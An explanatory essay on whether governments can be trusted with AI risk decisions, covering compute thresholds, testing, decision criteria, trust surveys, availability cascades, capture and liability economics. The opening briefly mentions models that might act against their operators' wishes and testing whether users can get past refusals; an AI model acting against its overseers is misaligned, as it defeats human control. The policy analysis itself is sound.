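# Can governments be trusted to make good risk decisions about machine learning?

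## What it means for a government to decide well about AI risk

Artificial intelligence policy covers the laws, orders, tests and subsidies through which governments influence who builds AI systems and who may use them. Since about 2023, a growing part of it has dealt with whether a new model is dangerous because it could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, mishandles personal data, or might act against the wishes of the people running it. Governments have passed statutes, set up testing institutes, asked companies for promises, and sometimes done nothing. A risk decision is a government's choice to permit, restrict, test, fund or ignore a technology that may cause harm.

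People who agree about the dangers of AI often disagree about whether to trust governments to make decisions about them. They disagree partly about the facts of particular governments, and partly because they haven't settled what it means to decide well, a question they can't answer by studying past decisions.

### The technology, and the terms that rules use

Machine learning is the method behind nearly all current AI. Engineers give a program a very large number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program (its parameters, or weights) until the outputs fit the examples. Because nobody writes out the rules the program follows, developers find out much of what a model can do by trying it. An official who wants to know whether a model is dangerous has no specification of its behaviour to inspect.

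A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a model drops out of the category as better ones appear. Lawmakers want a fixed threshold, and several have based theirs on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A common rule of thumb is to estimate this by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the model trains. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just below 10²⁵, the level above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose AI model (its legal term for a model that can serve many different tasks) poses "systemic risk". California's 2025 statute sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

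Compute is an attractive measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts and it leaves little room for dispute. But it is only loosely related to danger. A better training method can produce an equally capable model with far fewer operations, and a small model specialised in biology may worry officials more than a large one that writes marketing copy.

Pre-deployment evaluation tries to measure the danger more directly. Before release, testers check whether a model can do dangerous things, such as find and exploit a flaw in real software, and whether a persistent user can get past its refusals. Finding no problem is weaker evidence than finding one, since the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

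### Who decides

"The government" is shorthand for several bodies with very different powers over an AI developer.

A legislature can create new legal duties, such as requiring a developer to publish a safety plan, report accidents or pay for damage, and it can set fines for violations. It works slowly, and it writes statutes in general terms because they are hard to amend. The executive, meaning a president, governor or prime minister with their ministers, moves faster. It can decide what the state buys, restrict exports where a statute allows, and press companies for voluntary commitments, which are promises to a government that no law obliges them to keep. A president or governor can usually veto a bill. But an executive order mostly instructs officials, and it binds a private company only where existing law gives the executive that power.

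Agencies carry out the detailed work. Some write binding rules and investigate breaches, while others contribute mainly expertise. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no statutory power to forbid a release. Independent regulators differ from ordinary agencies because ministers cannot direct their decisions in individual cases. Europe's data-protection authorities are independent regulators, and they can order a company to stop processing residents' personal data, which may be enough to take a chatbot offline in a whole country. Courts can act only when someone brings a case. They can then award damages, suspend a rule or strike it down, and unlike the other bodies, they can bind the rest of the government.

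Multiple levels of government complicate this further. A US state can regulate AI developers until federal law overrides its rules (called preemption). In the European Union, common institutions make law for 27 countries and share enforcement with national authorities.

A single answer about whether to trust "government" is probably not very useful. Someone might reasonably trust a court to apply a statute fairly and still doubt that a legislature can estimate the chance of a disaster.

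### A good decision and a lucky outcome

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and officials estimate a 2% chance that it contains a flaw that would cause £10 billion of harm. A month of testing would cost £50 million in delay and have a 50% chance of catching the flaw if it exists. Testing would therefore reduce expected harm by 0.02 × 0.5 × £10 billion = £100 million, twice its cost. On these numbers, the officials should order the test.

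Suppose that nothing bad happens in 98 cases out of 100 if officials skip a month-long review of a model, and in 99 out of 100 if they order it. When nothing bad happens, the minister who skipped the review looks sensible, and the developer whose model was reviewed complains about a wasted month. An observer who sees only that the release went smoothly learns almost nothing about which choice the officials made, let alone whether it was right.

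Whether the test is worthwhile depends on the estimated chance of a flaw. The test breaks even at 1%. At 0.5% it would remove only £25 million of expected harm and would be a waste of money. Nobody can reliably tell 0.5% from 2% for a new kind of model, so competent people will disagree about the decision even when they agree on the arithmetic. An insurer can check its estimates against thousands of claims, but a government makes only a handful of large AI decisions, under conditions that change from one to the next, so it will not have a track record for a long time. Until then, people will have to judge its decisions mostly by how it made them.

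### Five tests

Five features of a government's decision can be checked before its outcome is known: what evidence it used, when it was made, whether its burden is proportionate to the risk, whether it was made independently of those who gain from it, and whether the government corrects it when the evidence changes.

The evidence test covers what officials looked at, whether it bore on the danger they were acting against, and whether outsiders could check it. Who supplies the evidence also matters a good deal. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) notes that officials tend to rely on academics and business leaders who have developed AI or invested in it. It also compares three public consultations on AI, which could have broadened the evidence but drew few responses. Australia received 510 submissions, the United States 326 and Colombia 73, more than half of them from academia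 in Colombia's case. None of the three governments advertised its consultation widely, and the paper found little sign that the comments changed policy. A ministry may still learn more about a model's hazards from a dozen good technical submissions than from ten thousand worried letters, but it will learn very little from them about which harms the population minds most.

Good timing means acting while the action can still change something. How long officials have depends on whether anyone can undo a model's release. A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published, because strangers will have copied them. Acting too early is also a failure if the technology the rule describes has changed by the time the rule takes effect.

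A decision is proportionate when the burden it imposes, including the benefits people lose when a useful product arrives late or never, is reasonable for the amount of risk it removes. A decision can fail this test by being too strict or too weak. Banning the model in the example above would be hard to defend if a month of testing would remove most of the danger. Asking for a one-page statement would be easy to meet but would remove almost none of it.

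A government decides independently if it would have made the same decision had somebody else stood to gain. The familiar worry is regulatory capture, where rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to govern. Governments also have their own stakes, since they buy AI systems, court investment and compete with other states. Politicians gain from being seen to act when repeated public discussion has made a danger feel more likely, a process called an availability cascade. These interests don't make a decision wrong, but they are a reason to check the evidence more carefully. A large developer may support a rule because it burdens smaller rivals, and the rule may still be a good one.

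The last test, correction, is whether officials set a date to review the decision, whether anyone collects the information that would show them to be mistaken, and whether they can loosen a rule as easily as tighten it. A reversal alone does not pass this test, because a new administration may scrap its predecessor's policy without any new evidence, only because it has different views or different supporters.

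These tests conflict, most plainly when officials must choose between acting quickly and waiting for evidence. A six-month study might show, for example, whether the chance of a flaw is 0.5% or 2%. If the developer keeps the weights, officials can allow the release during the study and withdraw the model if the risk proves too high. But if the developer plans to publish the weights next month, officials must decide before the study is finished. Reversibility seems the best guide to which test should take priority. The harder a release is to undo, the less evidence officials need to justify restricting it early. That reasoning has a limit, because people can describe almost any technology as potentially irreversible, and an official who accepted every such claim would restrict almost everything.

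A regulator's need for evidence also conflicts with its need for independence, because the people who know most about a frontier model usually work for the company that built it. A regulator that refuses to listen to them will be badly informed. Firms also plan around stable rules, so correcting a rule every six months imposes costs even when each correction is sensible.

### Who trusts governments on AI

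The broadest public survey is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), which covered 25 countries in early 2025. It questioned 3,605 adults in the United States and, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025), 28,333 elsewhere. The survey asked how much people trusted their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively, on a scale from "a lot" to no trust. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a median across the countries of 55% with at least some trust and 32% without. Trust was highest in India, at 89%, and lowest in Greece, at 22%.

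Ipsos, a polling company, put a similar question to 23,216 adults in 30 countries that spring, asking whether they trusted their government to regulate AI "responsibly". On average 54% did, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of statistics. That is close to Pew's overall figure, but the results for individual countries differ widely. In the United States, 31% expressed trust to Ipsos and 44% to Pew; in India, 65% and 89% did. The change from "effectively" to "responsibly" can hardly explain gaps of that size. Pew also counts "some" trust as trust, and the samples differ. Readers can conclude little from one country's figure unless they know what question was asked.

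Some pollsters compare trust in governments with trust in companies. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that, across 30 countries, fewer people trust companies that use AI to protect their data (48%) than trust governments to regulate AI. Americans lean the other way. When Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), based on 1,048 US adults, also ranks the federal government below AI companies, but Morning Consult asked about using AI responsibly rather than regulating it.

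Evidence about machine-learning researchers is thinner. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and found high trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest and low trust in national militaries. The survey predates ChatGPT and most of the laws now in dispute. A 2024 Pew survey of 1,013 US-based experts, summarised by Stanford HAI, found that 73% expected AI to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the US public. This optimism about AI doesn't show whether the experts trust the officials who regulate it.

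All of these figures measure how much people trust governments, which is separate from whether governments deserve that trust. Pew also asked about the European Union as a regulator, and Germans and the Dutch were among the most trusting, while Greeks and Italians were among the least. Since they were all judging the same institution, the overall quality of its decisions cannot explain the difference, though people may well feel the effects of those decisions differently.

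Party loyalty has a similar effect. In 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the US government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that by February 2026, a year into a Republican presidency, the figures were 61% for Republicans and 74% for Democrats. Some Democrats were presumably reacting to the new administration's actual AI policy, but Republicans saw the same policy and became less skeptical. Enthusiasm for AI matters too. In 19 of the 25 countries Pew surveyed, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it, and in Greece the difference was 35 percentage points.

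People can want AI regulation without trusting the government that would carry it out. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey that asked 14,239 people in seven countries how far they agreed "that AI requires regulation". Support was strong in every country, and trust in government did not predict it.

The same survey does bear on the proportion test, because how much innovation to give up for how much safety is partly a question of values, and the public has a legitimate say in that. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each respondent pairs of invented regulatory proposals that differed in whether the goal was safety or innovation, whether government or companies were in charge, and whether the scope was national or international. Respondents chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation, roughly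 four times the gap on either of the other two features. The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India, and in China it was too small to rule out chance.

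## The case that governments decide badly

Sceptics of government mostly blame incentives rather than stupid or corrupt officials. A capable, honest official who responds sensibly to voters, journalists, lobbyists and rival states can still make poor risk decisions, possibly for years. The argument relies on four mechanisms: public alarm that reinforces itself, voters who reward some precautions and ignore others, organised interests that shape rules in their own favour, and governments' weak technical knowledge combined with their strong military interest in AI.

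### How alarm feeds on itself

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. On its own, this heuristic would produce scattered individual mistakes. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) examines why millions of people sometimes make the same mistake at the same time.

Kuran and Sunstein describe two kinds of cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a danger take their cue from others who seem to believe in it. If a neighbour stops buying apples, that is some evidence that apples are dangerous, and each person who copies her seems to add more. Everyone may be behaving reasonably, but a hundred people copying one another have little more information than the first few had. In a reputational cascade, people who privately doubt the danger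 go along with it or keep quiet, because disagreeing would make them look callous. Anyone who relies on public discussion then hears more about the danger and less about the reasons to question it. Some people, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, deliberately try to start this process. They may be activists, companies, journalists or officials, and their motives may be selfish or unselfish.

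In 1989 American growers were spraying apples with a chemical called Alar, about 1% of which was UDMH, a carcinogen. Its manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a two-year rodent study. Animals given moderate amounts of Alar had developed no extra tumours, but those given high doses of UDMH had. From these interim results the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children would get cancer. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the evidence and put the risk at one in 111,000, but by then shops had taken apples off their shelves and many schools had stopped serving them. Washington State's apple industry lost at least $125 million in six months, and Uniroyal stopped selling Alar in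 the United States. The EPA later revised its estimate to one in 250,000, about a sixtieth of the campaign's figure.

Alar is a slightly odd example of bad government. The EPA's first risk estimate was much closer to its later one than the campaigners' estimate was, and the manufacturer withdrew the product itself. But the EPA then announced that it would seek changes to the law to make suspected carcinogens easier to ban. Scientists also disagreed about the danger. Kuran and Sunstein report that a United Nations panel found Alar harmless to people, and they acknowledge in a footnote that two other writers thought the case against it rested on solid science.

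The crash of TWA flight 800 in 1996, which killed 230 people, is a better example of officials giving way. No evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. Within 45 days, a White House commission nevertheless proposed extensive new measures against terrorism. President Clinton signed most of them into law within another month, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein see signs that the officials did not believe terrorists were responsible, but thought denying it would seem reckless.

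Kuran and Sunstein chose these cases because they fit the theory, so the cases can't show how often cascades mislead governments. They also accept that a campaign can do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem. But attention is limited, so a cascade about one danger can mean neglect of another. During the alarm over Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State affected by a chemical waste dump, poor diet and lack of exercise received almost no attention as national problems, though they were killing some 300,000 Americans a year. Kuran and Sunstein propose peer review, cost-benefit analysis and better protection of civil servants from sudden public demands. These changes could lead to more regulation of some risks and less of others.

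Journalists strongly influence which AI dangers come easily to mind. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, collected 31,252 English-language articles that outlets in six countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society, then sorted the harmful effects by type. Socioeconomic and environmental harms were the most common type overall, though they made up a much smaller share of coverage in India and Israel than in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and South Africa. Within the United States, left-leaning outlets concentrated on these harms, while right-leaning ones wrote most about malicious actors and misuse.

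Earlier studies differ on how partisan the coverage is. Allaham and colleagues cite a 2018 study of the British press in which right-leaning outlets stressed economics and national security, while left-leaning ones stressed discrimination and privacy. A 2023 study of headlines about ChatGPT and AI in general found no strong polarisation.

Differences of this size suggest that coverage does not depend only on the size of the danger, since a model that can help a hacker is about as useful to one in Sydney as to one in Tel Aviv. This fits the argument in *Precautions against What* (Sunstein, 2005) that availability helps to explain why nations fear different things. But the sample leaves out articles behind paywalls, and newspaper coverage is only indirect evidence of what ministers do. The findings also fit poorly with the worry that the press will rush governments into rules against AI catastrophe,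 since catastrophe was not the most common subject.

### Why elections reward the clean-up

A flood wall and a month of model testing both cost money now to prevent harm later. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) examined whether American voters reward that kind of spending. They compared county results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending in each county on disaster relief and on preparedness, controlling for lasting differences between counties and for national swings.

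Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per resident was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra estimate that each additional vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote, even when a project began and finished within one presidential term.

Preparedness was still very good value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced disaster damage in the following cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. Each dollar therefore saved a little over $7 in that cycle, and about $15 once they included savings in later cycles, adjusted for interest and the gradual decay of the defences. The federal government meanwhile spent an average of $195 million a year on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief. The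 $15 is an average, and the next project would probably return less, because governments tend to build the most urgent defences first.

The voters in this study were short-sighted: they rewarded relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, and gave no detectable credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. Unusually for short-sighted voters, they gave no extra credit for spending just before an election.

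Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit a year and removes a 2% yearly chance of a 100-unit loss. It saves society an expected 2 units a year, twice its cost. An official with two years left in office who skips it has a 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, chance of being in charge when the loss happens. An official who adopts it is certain to be blamed for the cost in both years. Skipping it is therefore better for the official's career unless voters would punish the disaster at least fifty times as severely as one year's cost.

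In this example the disaster is a hundred times as large as one year's cost, so voters who blamed officials in proportion would push them towards the right decision. But an official can lose office only once, and voters may blame a disaster on bad luck or the previous government. These limits on punishment matter more when the loss is larger and rarer. With a 0.02% yearly chance of a 10,000-unit loss, the measure is still worth 2 units a year, but the official's chance of facing the disaster over two years falls to about 0.04%. Voters would now have to punish the disaster 5,000 times as severely as a year's cost, which is impossible in an election. A catastrophic AI accident, if one is possible, would be a large, rare loss of this kind.

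Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In two national surveys of Americans, large majorities wanted more spending on it, even if it meant less money for relief or other programmes, or higher taxes. Respondents also rewarded hypothetical candidates more for prevention than for relief. In real referendums, prevention measures were as likely to pass as other measures. The researchers suggest that voters hear about relief because it follows a newsworthy disaster, but seldom hear about prevention. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes another study that traced opposition to preparedness spending to missing or mistaken information rather than to a lack of experience with disasters.

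Both sets of findings can be true, because a survey asks people to consider a choice that perhaps nobody raises with them before an election. Officials' incentives depend on how people vote, so those incentives are poor whether voters are ignorant or indifferent. The explanation still matters for the remedy, because publicity can do much more about ignorance than about indifference. The same doubt applies to the preference for safety that Lundgren and Tallberg found in their survey on AI. People may sincerely want safer AI and still never hear about the minister who funded a good testing programme.

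### Capture from both sides

Regulation often affects a few firms a great deal and everyone else slightly. Suppose a testing rule would cost each of five developers £100 million and bring 50 million people an average benefit of £20. The public would gain £1 billion and the firms would lose £500 million, so the rule is worth having. Each firm would still have good reason to spend tens of millions of pounds fighting the rule, while hardly anyone would give up an afternoon to defend £20. If officials hear mainly from the firms, they may weaken or drop a good rule without taking a bribe or even noticing a bias.

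Capture can also produce too much regulation. Licences, audits and paperwork often cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. If compliance costs £5 million a year, a developer with £10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of its revenue on it, while a developer with £20 million spends 25%. The larger firm may welcome the expense if it keeps the smaller one out of the market. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit.

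In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. The next month, *Time* magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to make the EU's AI law less burdensome for the company. Critics, including Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, later accused the leading laboratories of trying to capture their regulators. Meta had its own stake in the argument, because it published the weights of its models and a licensing system could have stopped it from doing so.

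A rule's exemptions are a better guide to its effect on competition than the lobbying around it. A rule that applies only to developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training does little to keep out start-ups, while a licence that every developer needs could keep out many. Influence can also come from inside the government. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became a White House adviser, influenced a 2026 federal order.

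### Expertise and military rivalry

Most legislators lack the training to judge experiments on AI models, so they fall back on subjects they already know. At the same Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Other senators asked about royalties for musicians and local newspapers. These concerns are legitimate, and senators are supposed to represent people who have them, but the exchange shows how a warning about one danger can turn into support for action on another.

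Some writers who take catastrophic AI risk seriously argue that regulation is justified only if somebody shows that governments would improve matters. They accept that private developers have poor incentives too, since much of the harm from an accident would fall on third parties whom nobody compensates. But most of the people whom an extreme AI accident could harm do not vote, because they live abroad or have not been born. These writers expect politicians to use whatever powers they receive to protect well-organised domestic groups, which do vote.

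These writers also doubt that successful campaigning would help for long. The American environmental movement won the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. The same procedures now delay railways and wind farms that would reduce emissions, while some oil and gas drilling gets through them more easily. A permit system for AI models might also end up working against its purpose.

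The argument goes further for military AI. Two states may both prefer mutual restraint to a race, but if each fears falling behind most of all and neither can check what the other is doing, each has a reason to race whatever the other does. The usual precedent is nuclear technology, where governments tightly restricted civilian power while building thousands of warheads. On this view, regulating AI would slow medicine and commerce while leaving the most dangerous uses unregulated.

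In April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary announced that Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on keeping advanced AI under human control, would be head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation). A government that cared only about jobs and copyright would have been unlikely to choose him. Civilian and military policy are also separate decisions. A state can build autonomous weapons however strictly it regulates OpenAI, so the weapons are a weak argument against the regulation. And if military systems depend on research that commercial developers pay for, slowing the developers would also slow the military, even if officials didn't intend it.

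The argument from incentives therefore seems too strong as a general prediction. It implies that governments would almost never take distant dangers seriously, but they sometimes do. It is more convincing as a warning about what happens to a safety law after its original supporters have moved on.

### When a warning changes little

Many people who expect governments to neglect AI risk hope that a serious but survivable accident would persuade governments to act. Pessimists point to the Covid-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Even after Covid, the world's governments did not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which can make a pathogen more contagious or more deadly and could start a pandemic if the pathogen leaked. Pessimists conclude that governments would be even less likely to cooperate on AI, which has far more commercial and military value.

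Covid is an imperfect test of this, because nobody has established that it came from a laboratory, and a clear accident might have had more effect. Governments have also taken some action. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, although that is much less than a worldwide ban.

Hurricane Katrina shows how a warning can fail. Healy and Malhotra report that in January 2005 Californian experts called the flood defences of the state's Central Valley a "ticking time bomb". Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and in 2006, while the pictures were still fresh, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the levees and pumps as one of the top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% of voters there named flood protection as the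 top concern, a very large fall even though the two questions differed.

A warning can also push a government the wrong way. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was possible, and the United States went on to build one. An official who learns that AI may be extraordinarily powerful might decide to restrain it, or that their own country must have it first.

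### Germany leaves nuclear power

Germany acted within days of the Fukushima accident. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's coalition of conservatives and Free Democrats had extended the lives of the country's seventeen reactors by an average of twelve years, according to *Germany's reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (2011), an analysis by the Polish research institute OSW. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima plant. Three days later, Merkel announced a three-month moratorium on the extension, and the government took eight older reactors offline. In one poll, more than 70% of Germans thought a similar disaster could happen in their country. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) gives an estimate of 250,000 protesters nationwide in the days and weeks after the accident.

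Baden-Württemberg, a rich state that Merkel's party had governed for 58 years, was due to vote on 27 March. On the day of Merkel's announcement, her economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, met industrial leaders. According to The Local's *Brüderle admits nuclear reversal electioneering* (2011), the meeting's minutes recorded him as saying that the coming elections put pressure on politicians and that "decisions were not always rational". The German broadcaster DW reported that Brüderle told parliament the report was wrong. Energy Daily reported that the industry federation that hosted the meeting said its own minutes had misrepresented him. Even without the minutes, the timing is suggestive, because the government reversed its policy before it had reviewed the safety of any German reactor.

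If the moratorium was meant to win the election, it failed. World Nuclear News' *Greens take reins in German state* reports that Merkel's party won 39.0% of the vote, too little to keep power with its coalition partner, while the Greens doubled their share to 24.2%. AFP (2011) reported that voters saw the reversal as electioneering. Plans to rebuild a railway station were also an issue, and had already caused months of violent protest, as OSW (2011) noted after the vote. By May the government had decided to close all the reactors by 2022.

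To estimate the cost of the closures, Jarvis and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants. They used it to predict how much each plant would have generated if the closed reactors had kept running, then compared this with actual generation. Coal plants and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost nuclear power. They first put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year. The published version, Jarvis (2022), lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. Most of the cost comes from deaths that the researchers attribute to additional air pollution. They conclude that the closures were worth the cost only if the risk of a nuclear accident was far higher than the evidence supports.

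Defenders of the exit reply that Germany had chosen it years before Fukushima. Gerhard Schröder's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens negotiated an end to nuclear power around 2000, and the exit became law in 2002. On this view, the 2010 extension departed from settled policy, and the 2011 decision restored it a few months later. This weakens the case as an example of an availability cascade. The older law would have closed some of the same reactors at around the same time, so the reaction to Fukushima caused only part of the estimated cost. Public support also outlasted the news coverage, with 81% of residents favouring the exit in a 2015 survey.

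But an older, more popular policy can still be a mistake. Coal smoke was killing people under the 2002 plan too. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, suggests that the exit stayed popular partly because people can picture a nuclear accident, whereas nobody can trace a particular death to a particular coal plant. Some Germans may understand the numbers and still, defensibly, prefer more frequent small harms to a remote chance of a very large one, but it is hard to believe that 81% had made that comparison. The government did poorly on evidence and proportion, and the availability heuristic probably caused harm over decades, beginning well before March 2011.

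### China, without elections or a free press

If elections and a free press caused most of these failures, a government without either should avoid most of them. China is an imperfect test of that idea because it differs from Germany and the United States in many other ways.

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI. The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, and it made providers guarantee the accuracy of their training data, which no developer of a large language model could honestly do. After a user reported prohibited content, the provider would have had three months to retrain the model so that it could not produce such content again. The final version, issued in July, called for effective measures to improve training data and the accuracy of output. It dropped the three-month deadline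 and the draft's specific fines, and it exempted research and development that did not lead to a public service. Both versions required content to uphold "core socialist values".

China's regulator corrected an unworkable draft within three months, which is faster than most legislatures. Outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from better technical advice, from Chinese AI companies, or from fear of falling behind the United States. All three pressures exist without competitive elections. The revision kept the political controls on content, which protect the government itself. China therefore avoids some of the distortions that elections cause, but it fails the test of independence, and voters can't punish it for that.

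China's regulators also act on emotive subjects, even without a free press. Rules on AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. Public demand is unlikely to explain a general leaning towards caution, since Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear preference for safety over innovation among their Chinese respondents. The rules may reflect real evidence of harm or official unease about what citizens confide to a machine, but it is difficult to find out which without independent reporting.

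## The case that governments are needed partners

Someone has to decide whether a frontier model is safe enough to release, and if a government doesn't, the developer will. The developer knows its model better than any official, but its owners would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, and being cautious may lose it customers to less careful rivals. It also lacks the information that intelligence services have, and nobody elected it. The case for involving governments rests more on these weaknesses in private decisions than on great confidence in officials.

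### A loss larger than the company

Suppose a model has a 0.5% chance each year of causing $2 trillion in harm. The expected loss is 0.005 × $2 trillion, or $10 billion a year. A developer worth $500 billion can lose no more than that, however much a court orders it to pay, so its own expected loss is 0.005 × $500 billion, or $2.5 billion a year. The other $7.5 billion falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if a government compensates them.

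Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages "judgment proof". *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows how being judgment proof weakens a firm's incentive to be careful. Let x be the cost of a firm's precautions, p(x) the chance of an accident given those precautions, and L the harm an accident would cause. The best level of precaution for society minimises x + p(x)L. A firm that has assets y, smaller than L, and cares only about its expected costs minimises x + p(x)y instead. If, for example, y is a quarter of L, the firm values any reduction in the chance of an accident at a quarter of its worth to society. A firm with very few assets may take no precautions at all.

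Suppose a safety programme costing $2 billion a year would cut the chance of disaster from 0.5% to 0.25%. It would save society $5 billion a year in expected harm but save the firm only $1.25 billion, so the firm would not fund it.

That result assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law required. Shavell finds that negligence gives firms with limited assets a stronger incentive, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability entirely. If the courts treated the $2 billion programme as proper care, the developer would spend $2 billion to avoid an expected liability of $2.5 billion. It would still refuse a $3 billion programme with the same effect, although society would gain from that too. A court also has to know what proper care is for a new kind of model, and it can hardly learn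 this without a public standard or expert body to consult.

A government could require developers to buy insurance. If the insurer can observe a firm's precautions, it will charge a careless firm more, and the premium will reflect the full expected harm. If it can't, insurance may give the firm less reason to be careful, because the firm no longer risks even its own assets. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility worth $200 million that must carry $1 billion of coverage for a nuclear plant. The utility might skip extra inspections and staff training if they wouldn't lower its premium. A $2 trillion disaster would probably bankrupt the insurers too.

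Another remedy, which Shavell (2005) examines, is to admit only firms with a minimum level of assets. Hardly any company could meet a $2 trillion requirement, and the rule would exclude firms that were able and willing to pay for the expected harm.

Direct safety regulation avoids these difficulties by requiring precautions before anything goes wrong. But Shavell cautions that its value depends on whether the regulator can devise good rules, and that a firm required only to obey those rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. The firm may therefore build too many dangerous systems, even if each one complies with the rules.

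The people who run AI companies could lose more than their shares, because a large enough disaster could kill them and their families. Some of them say publicly that this worries them. The $2.5 billion figure is therefore too low to describe how every executive thinks. But most of the gap remains, because an executive's own life is a tiny part of a loss that falls on everyone.

### Comparing real institutions

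None of this shows that a government would do better. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), the economist Harold Demsetz criticised economists who judged an existing arrangement a failure because it fell short of an ideal. He called this the "nirvana approach" and argued that the useful comparison is between arrangements that could actually exist, all of which are flawed. Conversable Economist's *Harold Demsetz Dissecting the Nirvana Viewpoint* (2021) adds that self-interested legislators will write the remedy for a market failure and self-interested regulators will carry it out.

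Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* mentions two of the real regulators Demsetz had in mind. The Civil Aeronautics Board restricted the entry of new airlines, and the Federal Communications Commission held back cable television. Both agencies had official reasons for their rules, which protected established companies from competition.

This is the strongest objection to the liability argument, and it applies to the other arguments for government as well. As a rough illustration, a perfect regulator in the example would order the $2 billion programme and save $5 billion. A real one might order an equally expensive programme that is mostly paperwork and reduces the chance of disaster by only a tenth. That would save $1 billion, so the country would be better off without the rule. The rule breaks even if it removes a fifth of the risk, so a regulator can be less than half as effective as the ideal one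 and still be worth having.

People who would leave AI to its developers have to make the same comparison. The flood defences of New Orleans and the panic over Alar show governments failing, but they don't show how a private developer would manage a risk that falls mostly on other people. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, argues that Demsetz himself took the nirvana approach in an earlier paper on property rights, by claiming to compare institutions while analysing only one.

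### Rules that bind every competitor

A developer that wants to be careful also has to worry about its rivals. Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year, and a proper testing programme costs $1 billion. A developer that tests alone releases its products later and loses another $4 billion in sales to its rival. If both test, each earns $9 billion. If only one does, it earns $5 billion and its rival earns $14 billion.

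Each firm earns more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does. Skipping can remain the better choice even if both boards care about safety. If each board values the added safety from one firm's testing at $1 billion, both prefer both firms testing ($9 billion in earnings plus $2 billion in safety) to neither testing ($10 billion in earnings). But a board that expects its rival to test still does better by skipping, since $14 billion plus $1 billion is more than $11 billion. A law that binds both firms reduces the earnings each gives up by testing from $5 billion to $1 billion, so both boards could sincerely support it.

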